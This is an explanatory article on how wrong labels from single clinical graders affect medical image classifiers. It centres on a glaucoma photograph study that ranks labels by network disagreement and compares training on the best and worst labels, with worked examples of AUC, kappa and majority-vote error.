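# Training a Medical Image Classifier on Labels from a Single Grader: How Wrong Labels, Spread Out or Concentrated, Affect It

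## How medical images are labelled and how a classifier is scored

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of the body and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers. Developers build one by giving a neural network many thousands of images, each with a label (the diagnosis or grade that a person assigned to it), and adjusting the network until its scores fit the labels. Clinicians often disagree about the same image, but most training images are labelled by only one clinician. Some of these labels are wrong, and the harm they do to the classifier depends on how many there are and which images they are on. Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation*, using 70,000 photographs of the eye that clinicians had graded for glaucoma risk.

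### One photograph and its label

The images are fundus photographs, which are flat colour images of the retina made by a camera that records light reflected from the back of the eye. A standard one covers 30 to 50 degrees and includes the macula and the optic nerve (Lim, Bellemo and colleagues, 2020, *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*). Screening programmes for diabetic eye disease take large numbers of these photographs, which can also show signs of glaucoma.

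Glaucoma is a progressive loss of nerve cells in the retina, often without symptoms until it is severe. It visibly changes the optic nerve head, the disc where the nerve leaves the eye. The hollow in the middle (the cup) grows, and the rim of nerve tissue around it thins. A photograph alone is not enough for a diagnosis, which also depends on an eye examination, a visual field test and often OCT, a scan of the retina's layers. There is also no agreed set of rules for identifying glaucoma in a photograph. In *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists*, Phene, Dunn and colleagues (2018) therefore asked graders to judge the risk on a four-step scale. Hsu and colleagues, who used the resulting labels, call this rating glaucoma suspect risk.

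| Grade | The grader's judgement | Follow-up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-glaucomatous | The disc does not look glaucomatous | In about 2 years | Do not refer |
| Low-risk suspect | Glaucoma is unlikely, but the disc is not quite normal | In about 1 year | Do not refer |
| High-risk suspect | The chance of glaucoma is even or better | In 4 to 6 months | Refer |
| Likely glaucoma | Glaucoma is almost certain | Probably treatment now | Refer |

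"Refer" means sending the patient for a full examination. Most of what follows concerns whether to refer, so a grader who confuses low risk with high risk makes an error that counts, unlike one who confuses the two lowest grades.

An example photograph from Hsu and colleagues shows how an image gets its label. All 43 graders in the project had studied written guidelines and passed a certification test. The grader who received this photograph first recorded whether the rim had a notch, whether there was bleeding near the disc, and how large the cup was relative to the disc, to the nearest tenth. The overall grade came last and was meant to be a "gut feel" about what the patient needed, with no formula linking features to risk. The grader chose "non-glaucomatous", although the cup was large, which is a recognised warning sign. A glaucoma specialist who later regraded the photograph without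 seeing the first answer put it at high risk. Hsu and colleagues could not tell whether the first grader had lost attention for a moment or lacked training. Without the regrading, which was part of their experiment, the photograph would have stayed in the training data as an eye with no sign of glaucoma.

### Why training images get one grade and test images get several

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets that share no images. The network learns from the training set. The tune set stays out of training, and developers use it to choose settings and to decide when training should stop. The test set stays out of both steps and supplies the final score. (Terms vary: many papers call the tune set a validation set, while Phene and colleagues use "validation" for their test sets.)

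In the glaucoma project, each of the 70,000 training photographs was labelled by one grader from a pool of 14 glaucoma specialists, 26 general ophthalmologists and 3 optometrists. Hsu and colleagues describe this set as single-graded, while Phene and colleagues list one or two grades per image for their own, larger training set of 86,618. Three glaucoma specialists from a pool of 11 independently graded each of the 1,508 tune photographs. Panels of three specialists, who could also see and answer one another's grades, graded the 1,205 photographs in the main test set.

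The reason for the difference is cost. Three readings of each tune photograph come to 4,524 readings; three readings of each training photograph would come to 210,000. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had more than 1.6 million training images of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, and judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have ophthalmologists relabel them all. Instead, they had specialists label a tune set 0.22% as large. Spending the money there makes sense because a wrong training label is one among many thousands, whereas a wrong test label causes a correct answer to be counted as a mistake, and a wrong tune label can skew every choice the developers make. This approach is common in medicine. Of the 60 studies that Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Deep learning with noisy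 labels in medical prediction problems*, more than half trained on labels with errors and evaluated on verified labels.

### From several grades to one reference label

When several people grade the same image, a project needs a rule for combining their answers into the reference label, the single answer it will treat as correct. The simplest rule is a majority vote among three or more people who have graded independently, which Phene and colleagues used for the tune set. In arbitration, two people grade independently and a senior colleague settles the cases where they differ. In adjudication, the graders see one another's answers and may revise their own until they agree or a rule ends the discussion.

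Phene and colleagues adjudicated the main glaucoma test set in two rounds. Three specialists first graded each photograph independently, then graded it again, in random order, with everyone's earlier grades and comments shown without names. After both rounds, the panels agreed on every feature and on the overall risk for only 594 photographs, 49.3% of the set. For the rest, the reference label was the median of the three second-round grades, which is the majority grade when two specialists agree.

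These rules leave different errors in the labels. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study of diabetic retinopathy in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient's images and a senior retina specialist decided only the disagreements. A mistake that both optometrists made would therefore end up in the reference labels. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used a majority vote of three consultants and dropped any eye on which all three differed. This removes eyes with no defensible label, but they are probably also the hardest eyes, and a classifier scores higher without them.

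Even a careful reference label can be wrong, because specialists assign it from a photograph. Phene and colleagues had two further test sets whose labels drew on more than a photograph. One covered 9,642 patients whose medical records showed whether a clinician had referred them or entered a glaucoma code. The other covered 346 patients whose diagnosis came from a full glaucoma examination.

### How a network learns from labels, including wrong ones

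A neural network is a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a photograph's pixel values as input and, for the risk scale, outputs four numbers between 0 and 1, one per grade. The last calculation, called softmax, makes these numbers add up to 1. In each training step, the network processes a small batch of photographs, a formula measures how far its outputs are from the recorded labels, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Phene and colleagues ran 250,000 steps with 16 photographs each, so the network processed every training photograph about 46 times.

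The procedure treats every recorded label as correct. For the photograph with the large cup, a network that had not trained on it gave probabilities of 0.02 to non-glaucomatous, 0.02 to low risk, 0.16 to high risk and 0.80 to likely glaucoma. The last two add up to a score of 0.96 for "refer". Cross-entropy, a standard error formula, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. With "non-glaucomatous" on record, the error is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. With "likely glaucoma" it would be −ln 0.80, or about 0.2. If a network gave this same good answer while training on the photograph, the large error would therefore adjust it strongly toward the wrong label.

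A network can reduce such errors in two ways. It can find a pattern that holds across many images, such as the link between a large cup and a high grade. It can also memorise, fitting the peculiarities of a single image so closely that it returns the recorded label for that image whatever the general pattern suggests. Large networks have ample capacity to do this. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments in which standard networks fit an entire data set with randomly assigned labels. Arpit and colleagues then found that networks tend to learn simple, general patterns first and fit the labels that contradict them later.

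That order is the reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted everything in the training set. Developers check the network on the tune set at intervals and keep the version that did best there. Hsu and colleagues decided when to stop based on the network's performance on the refer decision in the tune set. Early stopping needs trustworthy tune labels, because on the training labels alone, a later version that has memorised more of them looks better. It also makes the tune-set score slightly too high, since the developers picked the version that scored well on that set.

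Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network using 60,000 images of handwritten digits, some deliberately mislabelled. They stopped training at the peak of a quantity that is zero both when a network is guessing and when it is certain. Over 40 runs with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong, this lost 16.3 percentage points less test accuracy than the better of two simpler rules, training for all 200 passes or stopping when the training error levelled off. On images outside the training set, the predictions showed almost no trace of the wrong labels. However, the errors were random within each digit and unrelated to anything else in the image, so the network could not learn a pattern from them and apply it to new images. Clinicians' errors may be related to other features of the image, which could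 give a network such a pattern to learn.

Two other results from 2026 show that "patterns first, errors later" is a tendency with exceptions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 pictures, 1,400 of which were cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks barely got worse, and reached their best test performance after they had fitted every random label. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones in arithmetic tasks and on handwritten digits. Each training step in those experiments used the whole training set. The glaucoma networks trained on batches of 16 or 32 photographs, so the second result is less relevant to them than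 the first, which concerns deep image networks of broadly the same family.

### Accuracy and AUC

A trained classifier gives each photograph a score for "refer", and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is referred. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of referable patients the classifier refers, and reduces specificity, the share of non-referable patients it does not refer. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right at the chosen threshold.

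A classifier can have high accuracy without being useful if most of the images are negative. In the main glaucoma test set, 18.1% of the photographs were referable, so a program that ignored the photographs and referred nobody would be right about 82% of the time. The network that Phene and colleagues trained had a sensitivity of 80.0% and a specificity of 90.2% at its balanced threshold, which gives an accuracy of about 88%. That is only about six points higher, although the program would miss every referable case.

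The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, separates them far better, at 0.945 for the network and 0.5 for the program that refers nobody. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a simpler meaning for the area by comparing pairs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, counting a tie as half. Six invented photographs are enough to work it out by hand.

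| Photograph | Reference label | Score from a good model | Reversed score (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | Refer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | Refer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | Do not refer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E | Do not refer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| F | Do not refer | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine positive-negative pairs. Under the good model, A and B each score higher than D, E and F, while C scores higher than E and F but lower than D. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

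Accuracy depends on the threshold as well. At 0.5 the good model gets four of the six photographs right, missing C and wrongly referring D. If all its scores are halved, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the model refers nobody and accuracy falls to three in six. Because AUC measures only the ranking, it is suitable for comparing models before anyone has fixed a threshold, but it does not show whether a particular threshold will work in a clinic. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, endorses AUC for classifying whole images but notes that when disease is rare, the many healthy cases can hide small changes in how well a model finds the sick ones.

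The last column of the table reverses every score. A and B now score lower than all three negatives, and C scores higher than D but lower than E and F. The positive case scores higher in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.11, which is 1 minus the original 0.89. Reversing any set of scores changes the AUC to 1 minus its original value, because the higher-scoring case in each pair becomes the lower-scoring one, and ties still count as half.

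*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 however common the disease is, while some other measures have no such fixed value for chance. A model with an AUC near 0.5 ranks patients about as well as chance. A model with an AUC of 0.11 separates sick patients from healthy ones just as well as a model with 0.89, but it ranks the healthy patients above the sick.

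## How often one grader is wrong, and what three graders correct

Accuracy and AUC compare a classifier with reference labels, which also come from clinicians. How informative these scores are therefore depends on how often one clinician is wrong and how many of those errors a panel of three removes.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and error

Studies of graders measure three things that are easy to confuse. Disagreement is the share of images on which two graders give different answers. Inconsistency is the share on which one grader gives different answers when grading the same image twice. Error is the share on which a grader's answer differs from a better reference, such as an adjudicated label or the result of a full examination. Error is what matters for training labels, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to produce the reference.

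When two graders answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong, so graders who disagree on 20% of images have an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate may be much higher, because they can also both be wrong on images where they agree. A single grader can also be consistent but wrong, for example by always mistaking a speck of dust for a lesion.

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) report that two experts grading photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-grade scale agreed 55.4% of the time, and that an expert who saw the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The rates are similar for pathologists who examine biopsies of pigmented skin lesions. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) tested 187 of them in ten US states in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*.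 *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that these pathologists agreed with one another in 55% of readings and with their own earlier readings in 67%. They reread the same glass slides at least eight months later, according to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) cite rates for radiologists diagnosing tuberculosis, who disagree with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

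In all three fields, graders disagreed with themselves about two-thirds to four-fifths as often as they disagreed with one another. Having one clinician grade every image would therefore remove only a minority of the disagreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is hard to compare between projects, because graders agree partly by luck, and more often when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

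κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own proportions of answers but assigned them to images at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, asked two ophthalmologists whether each of 3,261 photographs was good enough to grade. The ophthalmologists agreed on 84.8%. One accepted 74.7% and the other 76.7%, so by chance they would agree on 63.2%, both accepting 57.3% and both rejecting 5.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.848 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), or 0.59. Each ophthalmologist also regraded a sample a week later, and their kappas with their own earlier answers were 0.78 and 0.94.

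Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when disease is rare. Suppose two graders each refer 5 of 100 patients, but never the same patient. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

For the severity of diabetic retinopathy, Lim and colleagues give a typical kappa of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experienced pathologists independently diagnosed 792 suspected melanomas. A version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, the earliest stage. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was non-invasive melanoma.

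These values are only roughly comparable, since kappa also depends on the grading scale. In *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders* (Laurik-Feuerstein, Sapahia and colleagues, 2022), eight people rated the quality of 200 fundus photographs. The median kappa was 0.56 with four categories. Merging categories raised it to 0.64 with three and 0.67 with two, although the graders' original answers had not changed. Many studies, including this one, also use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

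### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that three graders each get a yes-or-no question wrong on 10% of images, and that they err independently, meaning that one grader's mistake on an image doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) or when all three do (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). That is 2.8% of images, so a majority vote removes 72% of the errors a single grader would make.

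Real images differ in difficulty. The same 10% could be an average over many easy images and a few hard ones:

| Images | Share of the set | One grader wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 100% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 35.2% |
| Easy and hard together | 100% | 10% | 7.2% |

In the mixed set, the majority vote of three graders removes only 28% of a single grader's errors, and nearly all of the remaining errors are on hard images. Adding more graders helps little. A majority vote of nine would be wrong on 5.3% of the mixed set, compared with 0.09% if all images were equally difficult.

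Agreement figures can hide this problem. Two graders disagree on 18% of images when all are equally difficult but on only 13.5% of the mixed set, even though the panel's labels are worse for the mixed set. All three graders give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of the mixed set, and a procedure that reviews only disputed images will never find these errors.

When most graders would misread an image, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single grader. If 60% of graders would misread it, perhaps because it shows a rare sign or a convincing artefact, a panel of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a panel of nine 73% of the time. A classifier that has learned the graders' common mistake then scores better against the panel's labels than one that reads the image correctly.

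There is good evidence that disagreement clusters on recognisable images. In the retinal photographs that Raghu and colleagues studied, graders disagreed about whether to refer the patient on more than 20% of images. Networks trained to predict from the photograph alone which images graders would disagree on reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC would be about 0.5 if disagreement were equally likely on every image.

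### Majority vote against adjudication

Krause and colleagues compared the two methods in a 2018 study of diabetic retinopathy. The study's networks are long out of date, but its comparison of graders is still useful. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs, then discussed each disagreement until they settled on a grade. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. The specialists' agreed grade was the reference for the 1,813 photographs of adequate quality. Of these, 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy, the usual threshold for referral.

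| Grader | Referable photographs missed | False alarms among the rest | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 25.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Retina specialist B | 25.6% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Retina specialist C | 17.9% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Majority of the specialists | 11.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 24.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 25.1% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 23.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
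| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 16.2% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Five of the six graders each missed about a quarter of the referable photographs. Single graders still look reliable in the last column, which is calculated from the other two, because most of the photographs show little or no disease. Their errors are class-dependent noise, because a single grader's label was at least nine times as likely to be wrong for a referable photograph as for a non-referable one.

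Taking the specialists' majority vote cut their errors by between a third and a half, but the vote still missed 25 of the 210 referable photographs. The majority had graded 22 of those 25 as showing no retinopathy, and only discussion corrected them. Across the whole set, adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97.

The ophthalmologists' majority vote reduced misses to 16.2%, close to the 15.1% expected if their errors were independent. It did not reduce false alarms. The panel wrongly referred 31 photographs, when independent errors would have produced one or two. Shared mistakes are a likely reason. A retina specialist reviewed all 193 photographs on which the majority grade differed from the adjudicated one, and attributed 39 of the differences to artefacts. The majority had graded 33 of those 39 too high. Dust and lens flaws leave similar marks on many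 photographs, and these can look like small lesions to every grader. The ophthalmologists and the specialists may also have applied the referral threshold differently, since the specialists had graded 20 of the 31 photographs as mild, just below it.

This comparison probably overstates the specialists' accuracy, because their own discussion produced the reference. They discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so any error all three made counts as a correct answer.

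A weak reference can also hide a network's improvement. When Krause and colleagues gave their networks sharper images, the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but by less than one percentage point against the specialists' majority vote. Most likely, the sharper images helped the networks find tiny lesions that the majority had missed. In their journal abstract, Krause and colleagues also credit a small adjudicated tune set, along with sharper images, for a rise in AUC from 0.934 to 0.986 on moderate or worse disease. However, the final network also had a new design and many more training images, so the study does not show how much the tune set contributed.

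The glaucoma tune labels came from a majority vote without discussion, so they are closer to the "majority of the specialists" row than to an adjudicated reference. Graders may also share more mistakes on glaucoma than on retinopathy, because there are no agreed rules for reading glaucoma from a photograph.

### How a few wrong reference labels change a model's score

Screening programmes rarely have three readings of every image. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a retinopathy classifier on 736,083 photographs from a nationwide programme in China. One trained grader read each photograph. A second grader read every photograph the first had marked as referable but only 15% of the others, and a more senior grader settled any differences. Most of the negative labels therefore came from a single grader,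 while every positive label was based on at least two readings.

Against these labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 79.6%, well below the 92.5% reported from its original validation. Wang and colleagues then randomly sampled the photographs on which the classifier and the label disagreed. Two ophthalmologists regraded them without seeing the earlier answers, and a senior colleague resolved any differences between the two.

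| Disagreement | Photographs in the full set | Regraded | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "refer", classifier "do not refer" | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Label "do not refer", classifier "refer" | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

These rates imply about 8,900 wrong labels in the full set, or 1.2%. Correcting them raised the estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%, and specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. This small share of errors had a large effect because only 6.2% of the photographs had a positive label. About 5,900 of those 45,740 labels were wrong, and each had counted as a case that the classifier missed.

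Those wrong positive labels had all passed a second reading, which suggests that graders were making the same mistakes. Among the photographs that turned out to show no retinopathy, the most common source of confusion was high myopia (severe short-sightedness that changes how the retina looks), which accounted for 28.5% of these errors.

The correction is biased in the classifier's favour. Wang and colleagues changed a label only where it conflicted with the classifier, so every change turned a mistake by the classifier into a correct answer. They also spot-checked photographs on which the label and the classifier agreed, and found errors in 2.5% of 200 positives and 0.1% of 1,000 negatives. They judged these rates too low to matter much. Applying them to the full set would lower the corrected sensitivity to about 90.5%. However, the 0.1% comes from a single photograph, and the sample is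 also compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which would lower sensitivity to about 88%.

An earlier study in Thailand shows how large this bias can be. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a classifier with the regular graders of a national screening programme. A panel adjudicated mainly the photographs on which the two disagreed, and the graders' sensitivity came out at 73.4% and the classifier's at 96.8%. The panel then adjudicated a random 5% of the photographs on which grader and classifier had agreed, and overturned 3.8% of those answers. Extrapolating this result to all the agreed photographs lowered the graders' sensitivity to 61.1% and the classifier's to 86.2%.

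### Cases with no single correct label

All these error rates assume that each image has a correct label, which some clinicians would dispute. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* points out that pathologists judge features such as size and symmetry on more or less continuous scales with "no objective break points". Each pathologist has to choose a threshold. A label that differs from the reference may reflect a different threshold, and a majority vote only identifies the most common threshold.

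The melanoma panel gives this objection some support. The diagnosis from routine care differed from the panel's on 118 of the 792 lesions (14.9%), but the eight panel members were unanimous on only 11 of those 118, so this figure may overstate the error rate of single-grader labels. On 72 lesions, no diagnosis received five votes and the most experienced member decided alone, which makes the panel's reference for those lesions in effect a single-grader label. Haggenmüller and colleagues report that this pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and that 37 of the 72 lesions received that label.

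Many disagreements between graders are about facts. Of the 193 differences that the retina specialist reviewed for Krause and colleagues, 74 concerned lesions that graders had missed and 39 concerned artefacts. Only 26 were about how extensive the lesions were, which is a matter of degree. A split vote can also have a clear resolution. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs, one that every grader had judged free of retinopathy and one that had received widely varying grades. After discussion, adjudicators graded both "no retinopathy".

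Discussion cannot settle every disagreement. The retina specialists resolved many of theirs by agreeing on tighter definitions, and another panel could have chosen different ones. For skin lesions, adding second opinions raised agreement between pairs of readings only from 54.8% to 64.3%. When competent graders would still disagree after discussion, the share who would refer the patient describes the image better than a label of "refer" or "don't refer". A single-grader label records only one answer sampled from that split.

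## The glaucoma experiment: training on the best and the worst labels

Hsu and colleagues had 70,000 photographs, each labeled by one grader from a pool of 43. They wanted to know which labels were wrong, how much the wrong ones harmed a classifier, and whether a project that could find them would need fewer labels. Having specialists regrade everything would have cost too much, so they used neural networks to look for suspicious labels. They could check the results against the 1,508 tune photographs, each graded by three glaucoma specialists.

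### Scoring a label with a network that never saw it

A network's output is a poor check on the labels it trained on, because the network may have memorised them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, avoided this problem by splitting the data at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half and used it to predict the labels in the other, then repeated this with the halves swapped. They kept only the labels that matched the predictions, and called the method noisy cross-validation.

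A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that 20% of the labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong, and that a network trained on them is also wrong on 20% of new images. If the network's mistakes are independent of the label mistakes, the label and the prediction are both right on 64% of images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore match on 68% of images, and 94% of the matching labels (64/68) are correct. Keeping only the matching labels reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%, but it also discards a fifth of the correct ones.

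The check depends on graders' mistakes being independent. If graders make the same mistake on the same kind of photograph throughout the data, networks trained on either half can learn it. The wrong labels then match the predictions and pass the check.

Hsu and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the choice between keeping and discarding a label with a graded score, and they ranked the "refer" and "do not refer" labels separately. Their version, stratified noisy cross-validation, has six steps:

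1. Split the 70,000 photographs at random into two halves.
2. Train one network on each half.
3. Run each network on the half it did not train on, and use its output to give every label there a quality score.
4. Rank the "refer" labels by score, and rank the "do not refer" labels in a list of their own.
5. Take the best labels from both lists, keeping the share of "refer" labels the same as in the full data. A set of 1,000, for example, has 236 "refer" labels and 764 "do not refer" labels.
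6. Train a new network on the selected photographs only.

To study the harm that bad labels do, they also ran the last two steps with the worst labels in place of the best.

The separate lists are necessary because the half-data networks recognised healthy eyes much better than suspicious ones. On the tune set, they correctly classified 90% and 91% of the non-referable photographs but only 45% and 43% of the referable ones. A correct "refer" label was therefore more likely to conflict with the prediction than to match it. With a single list, the 1,000 highest-scoring labels would have included no "refer" labels.

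The score uses p, the highest of the network's four probabilities, one for each grade on the risk scale. The network predicts the grade with that probability.

- Quality score = +p if the predicted grade and the recorded grade lead to the same referral decision.
- Quality score = −p if they lead to opposite decisions.

Two photographs from the study show how it works:

| Photograph | Recorded grade | Probabilities, from non-glaucomatous to likely glaucoma | Predicted grade | Quality score |
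|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye with a large cup | Non-glaucomatous | 0.02, 0.02, 0.16, 0.80 | Likely glaucoma | −0.80 |
| Eye with a tilted disc | High-risk suspect | 0.30, 0.31, 0.25, 0.14 | Low-risk suspect | −0.31 |

A glaucoma specialist later reversed the referral decision on both photographs. The second eye is probably very short-sighted, which can tilt the optic disc and make it look glaucomatous. Both labels conflict with the prediction, but only the score for the eye with the large cup shows much confidence. If the grader had labeled that eye "high-risk suspect", its score would have been +0.80, because high risk and likely glaucoma both mean "refer". The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.25, so no score falls between −0.25 and 0.25.

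Hsu and colleagues point out that this formula can give a score the wrong sign. For example, when the four grades have probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the predicted grade is "low-risk suspect", which means no referral, although the two referable grades add up to 0.55. This cannot happen when the highest probability is above 0.5, so the flaw affects only the middle of the ranking.

### A specialist regrades the lowest-scoring photographs

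A low score means only that a network and a grader disagree. To find out which was right, Hsu and colleagues sent the 1,277 photographs with the lowest scores to a glaucoma specialist who had not labelled any of them. The specialist did not see the earlier grades or know why these photographs had been chosen.

| First label | Specialist: refer | Specialist: do not refer |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 94 | 667 |
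| Do not refer | 372 | 144 |

The specialist reversed the referral decision on 1,039 photographs (667 + 372), or 81%. Hsu and colleagues also report a figure of 85%, which counts every change of grade, including about 50 photographs that moved between two grades on the same side of the referral line, such as from non-glaucomatous to low risk. Their abstract gives 85% as the rate at which the specialist agreed with the network over the first grader, but the rate for the referral decision, which the quality score measures, is 81%.

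The specialist did not regrade any photographs with high or average scores, so there is no direct measure of how many labels would have changed anyway. If the photographs had been so ambiguous that either decision was equally likely, a second opinion would have reversed about half of the decisions. When three glaucoma specialists graded 411 photographs from the main test set for Phene and colleagues, each differed from the panel's referral decision on about 18% of them. The 81% rate here is far above both figures, so most of these first labels were probably wrong.

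Some doubt remains about individual photographs, because one specialist's answer is also a single-grader label. In one case, the first grader and the specialist both chose "non-glaucomatous", while the network predicted "likely glaucoma" with a probability of 0.49. Another glaucoma specialist who reviewed the photograph agreed with the network. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) describes a photograph from a glaucoma project to which different graders gave all four grades on a four-step risk scale. The specialist and the network may also have shared some mistakes, since glaucoma specialists supplied most of the networks' training labels.

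Hsu and colleagues reviewed selected photographs with the second specialist to see what had gone wrong. Most commonly, the first grader had missed a clear sign of glaucoma, such as a large cup. They found no such pattern among the photographs that the first grader had wrongly referred, although the table has nearly twice as many of those. The specialist's regrading also changed the answer on nerve fibre layer damage in 34% of the photographs, on rim notches in 19% and on bleeding near the disc in 9%.

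The 1,277 photographs seem to have come from a different ranking than the one behind the training sets. In the regrading, 761 had a first label of "refer", but Hsu and colleagues report elsewhere that only 37.1% of the 1,000 lowest-scoring labels were "refer". Even if the next 277 were all "refer", the total would be only 648. The eye with the tilted disc also seems out of place, because its score was −0.31 and the scores of conflicting labels cluster around −0.4, so thousands of photographs should rank below it. The regrading may have used an earlier version of the networks or of the score. Its result is still good evidence that confident disagreement points to wrong labels, but the 81% may not hold for the sets of worst labels used in training.

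### Wrong labels that a score misses

The regrading measures how often a flagged label is wrong, but not how many wrong labels received good scores. Measuring that requires data in which the wrong labels are already known.

Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, took 10,788 photographs whose retinopathy labels senior ophthalmologists had repeatedly checked. They reversed 648 labels, or 6%, and trained a network for eight passes through the data. Their method records the network's error on each photograph after every pass and flags photographs whose error stays high or fluctuates. It found 488 of the 648 wrong labels (75%) and also flagged 492 correct ones, so a flagged label was about as likely to be right as wrong. The wrong labels it missed included some on photographs of diseased eyes that were blurred or showed small lesions,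 and some on photographs of healthy eyes with water spots or reflections that resembled lesions. Clinicians tend to mislabel the same kinds of photographs, so the method would probably find a smaller share of their errors than of errors placed at random.

Detection can also fail on random errors. Park and Park (2026), in *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation*, reversed labels at random in a public set of 101,423 glaucoma photographs. Their score separated the reversed labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.938 when 0.1% of labels were reversed, but only 0.574 when 10% were. This score is much coarser than the one in the glaucoma study. It divides the data into fifths, gives each photograph the average error of its fifth, and repeats this with new random divisions until differences between photographs emerge. The AUCs come from 1,000 repetitions, and results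 at high noise rates were still improving after 100,000. The weak result at 10% is therefore a poor guide to how well a score that rates each photograph separately would work.

### The best labels against the worst

In the main experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained one network on the best labels and another on the same number of the worst labels, and repeated this for a range of set sizes. The table shows each network's AUC for the refer decision on the tune set. The last column is the number of photographs in both training sets, calculated from the set sizes.

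| Labels in each set | AUC, best labels | AUC, worst labels | Photographs in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.848 | 0.301 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.917 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0.940 | 0.212 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 0.950 | 0.369 | 0 |
| 35,000 | 0.951 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 10,000 |
| 45,000 | 0.949 | 0.927 | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 30,000 |
| 55,000 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 40,000 |
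| 60,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 50,000 |
| 65,000 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 60,000 |
| 70,000 (all) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 70,000 |

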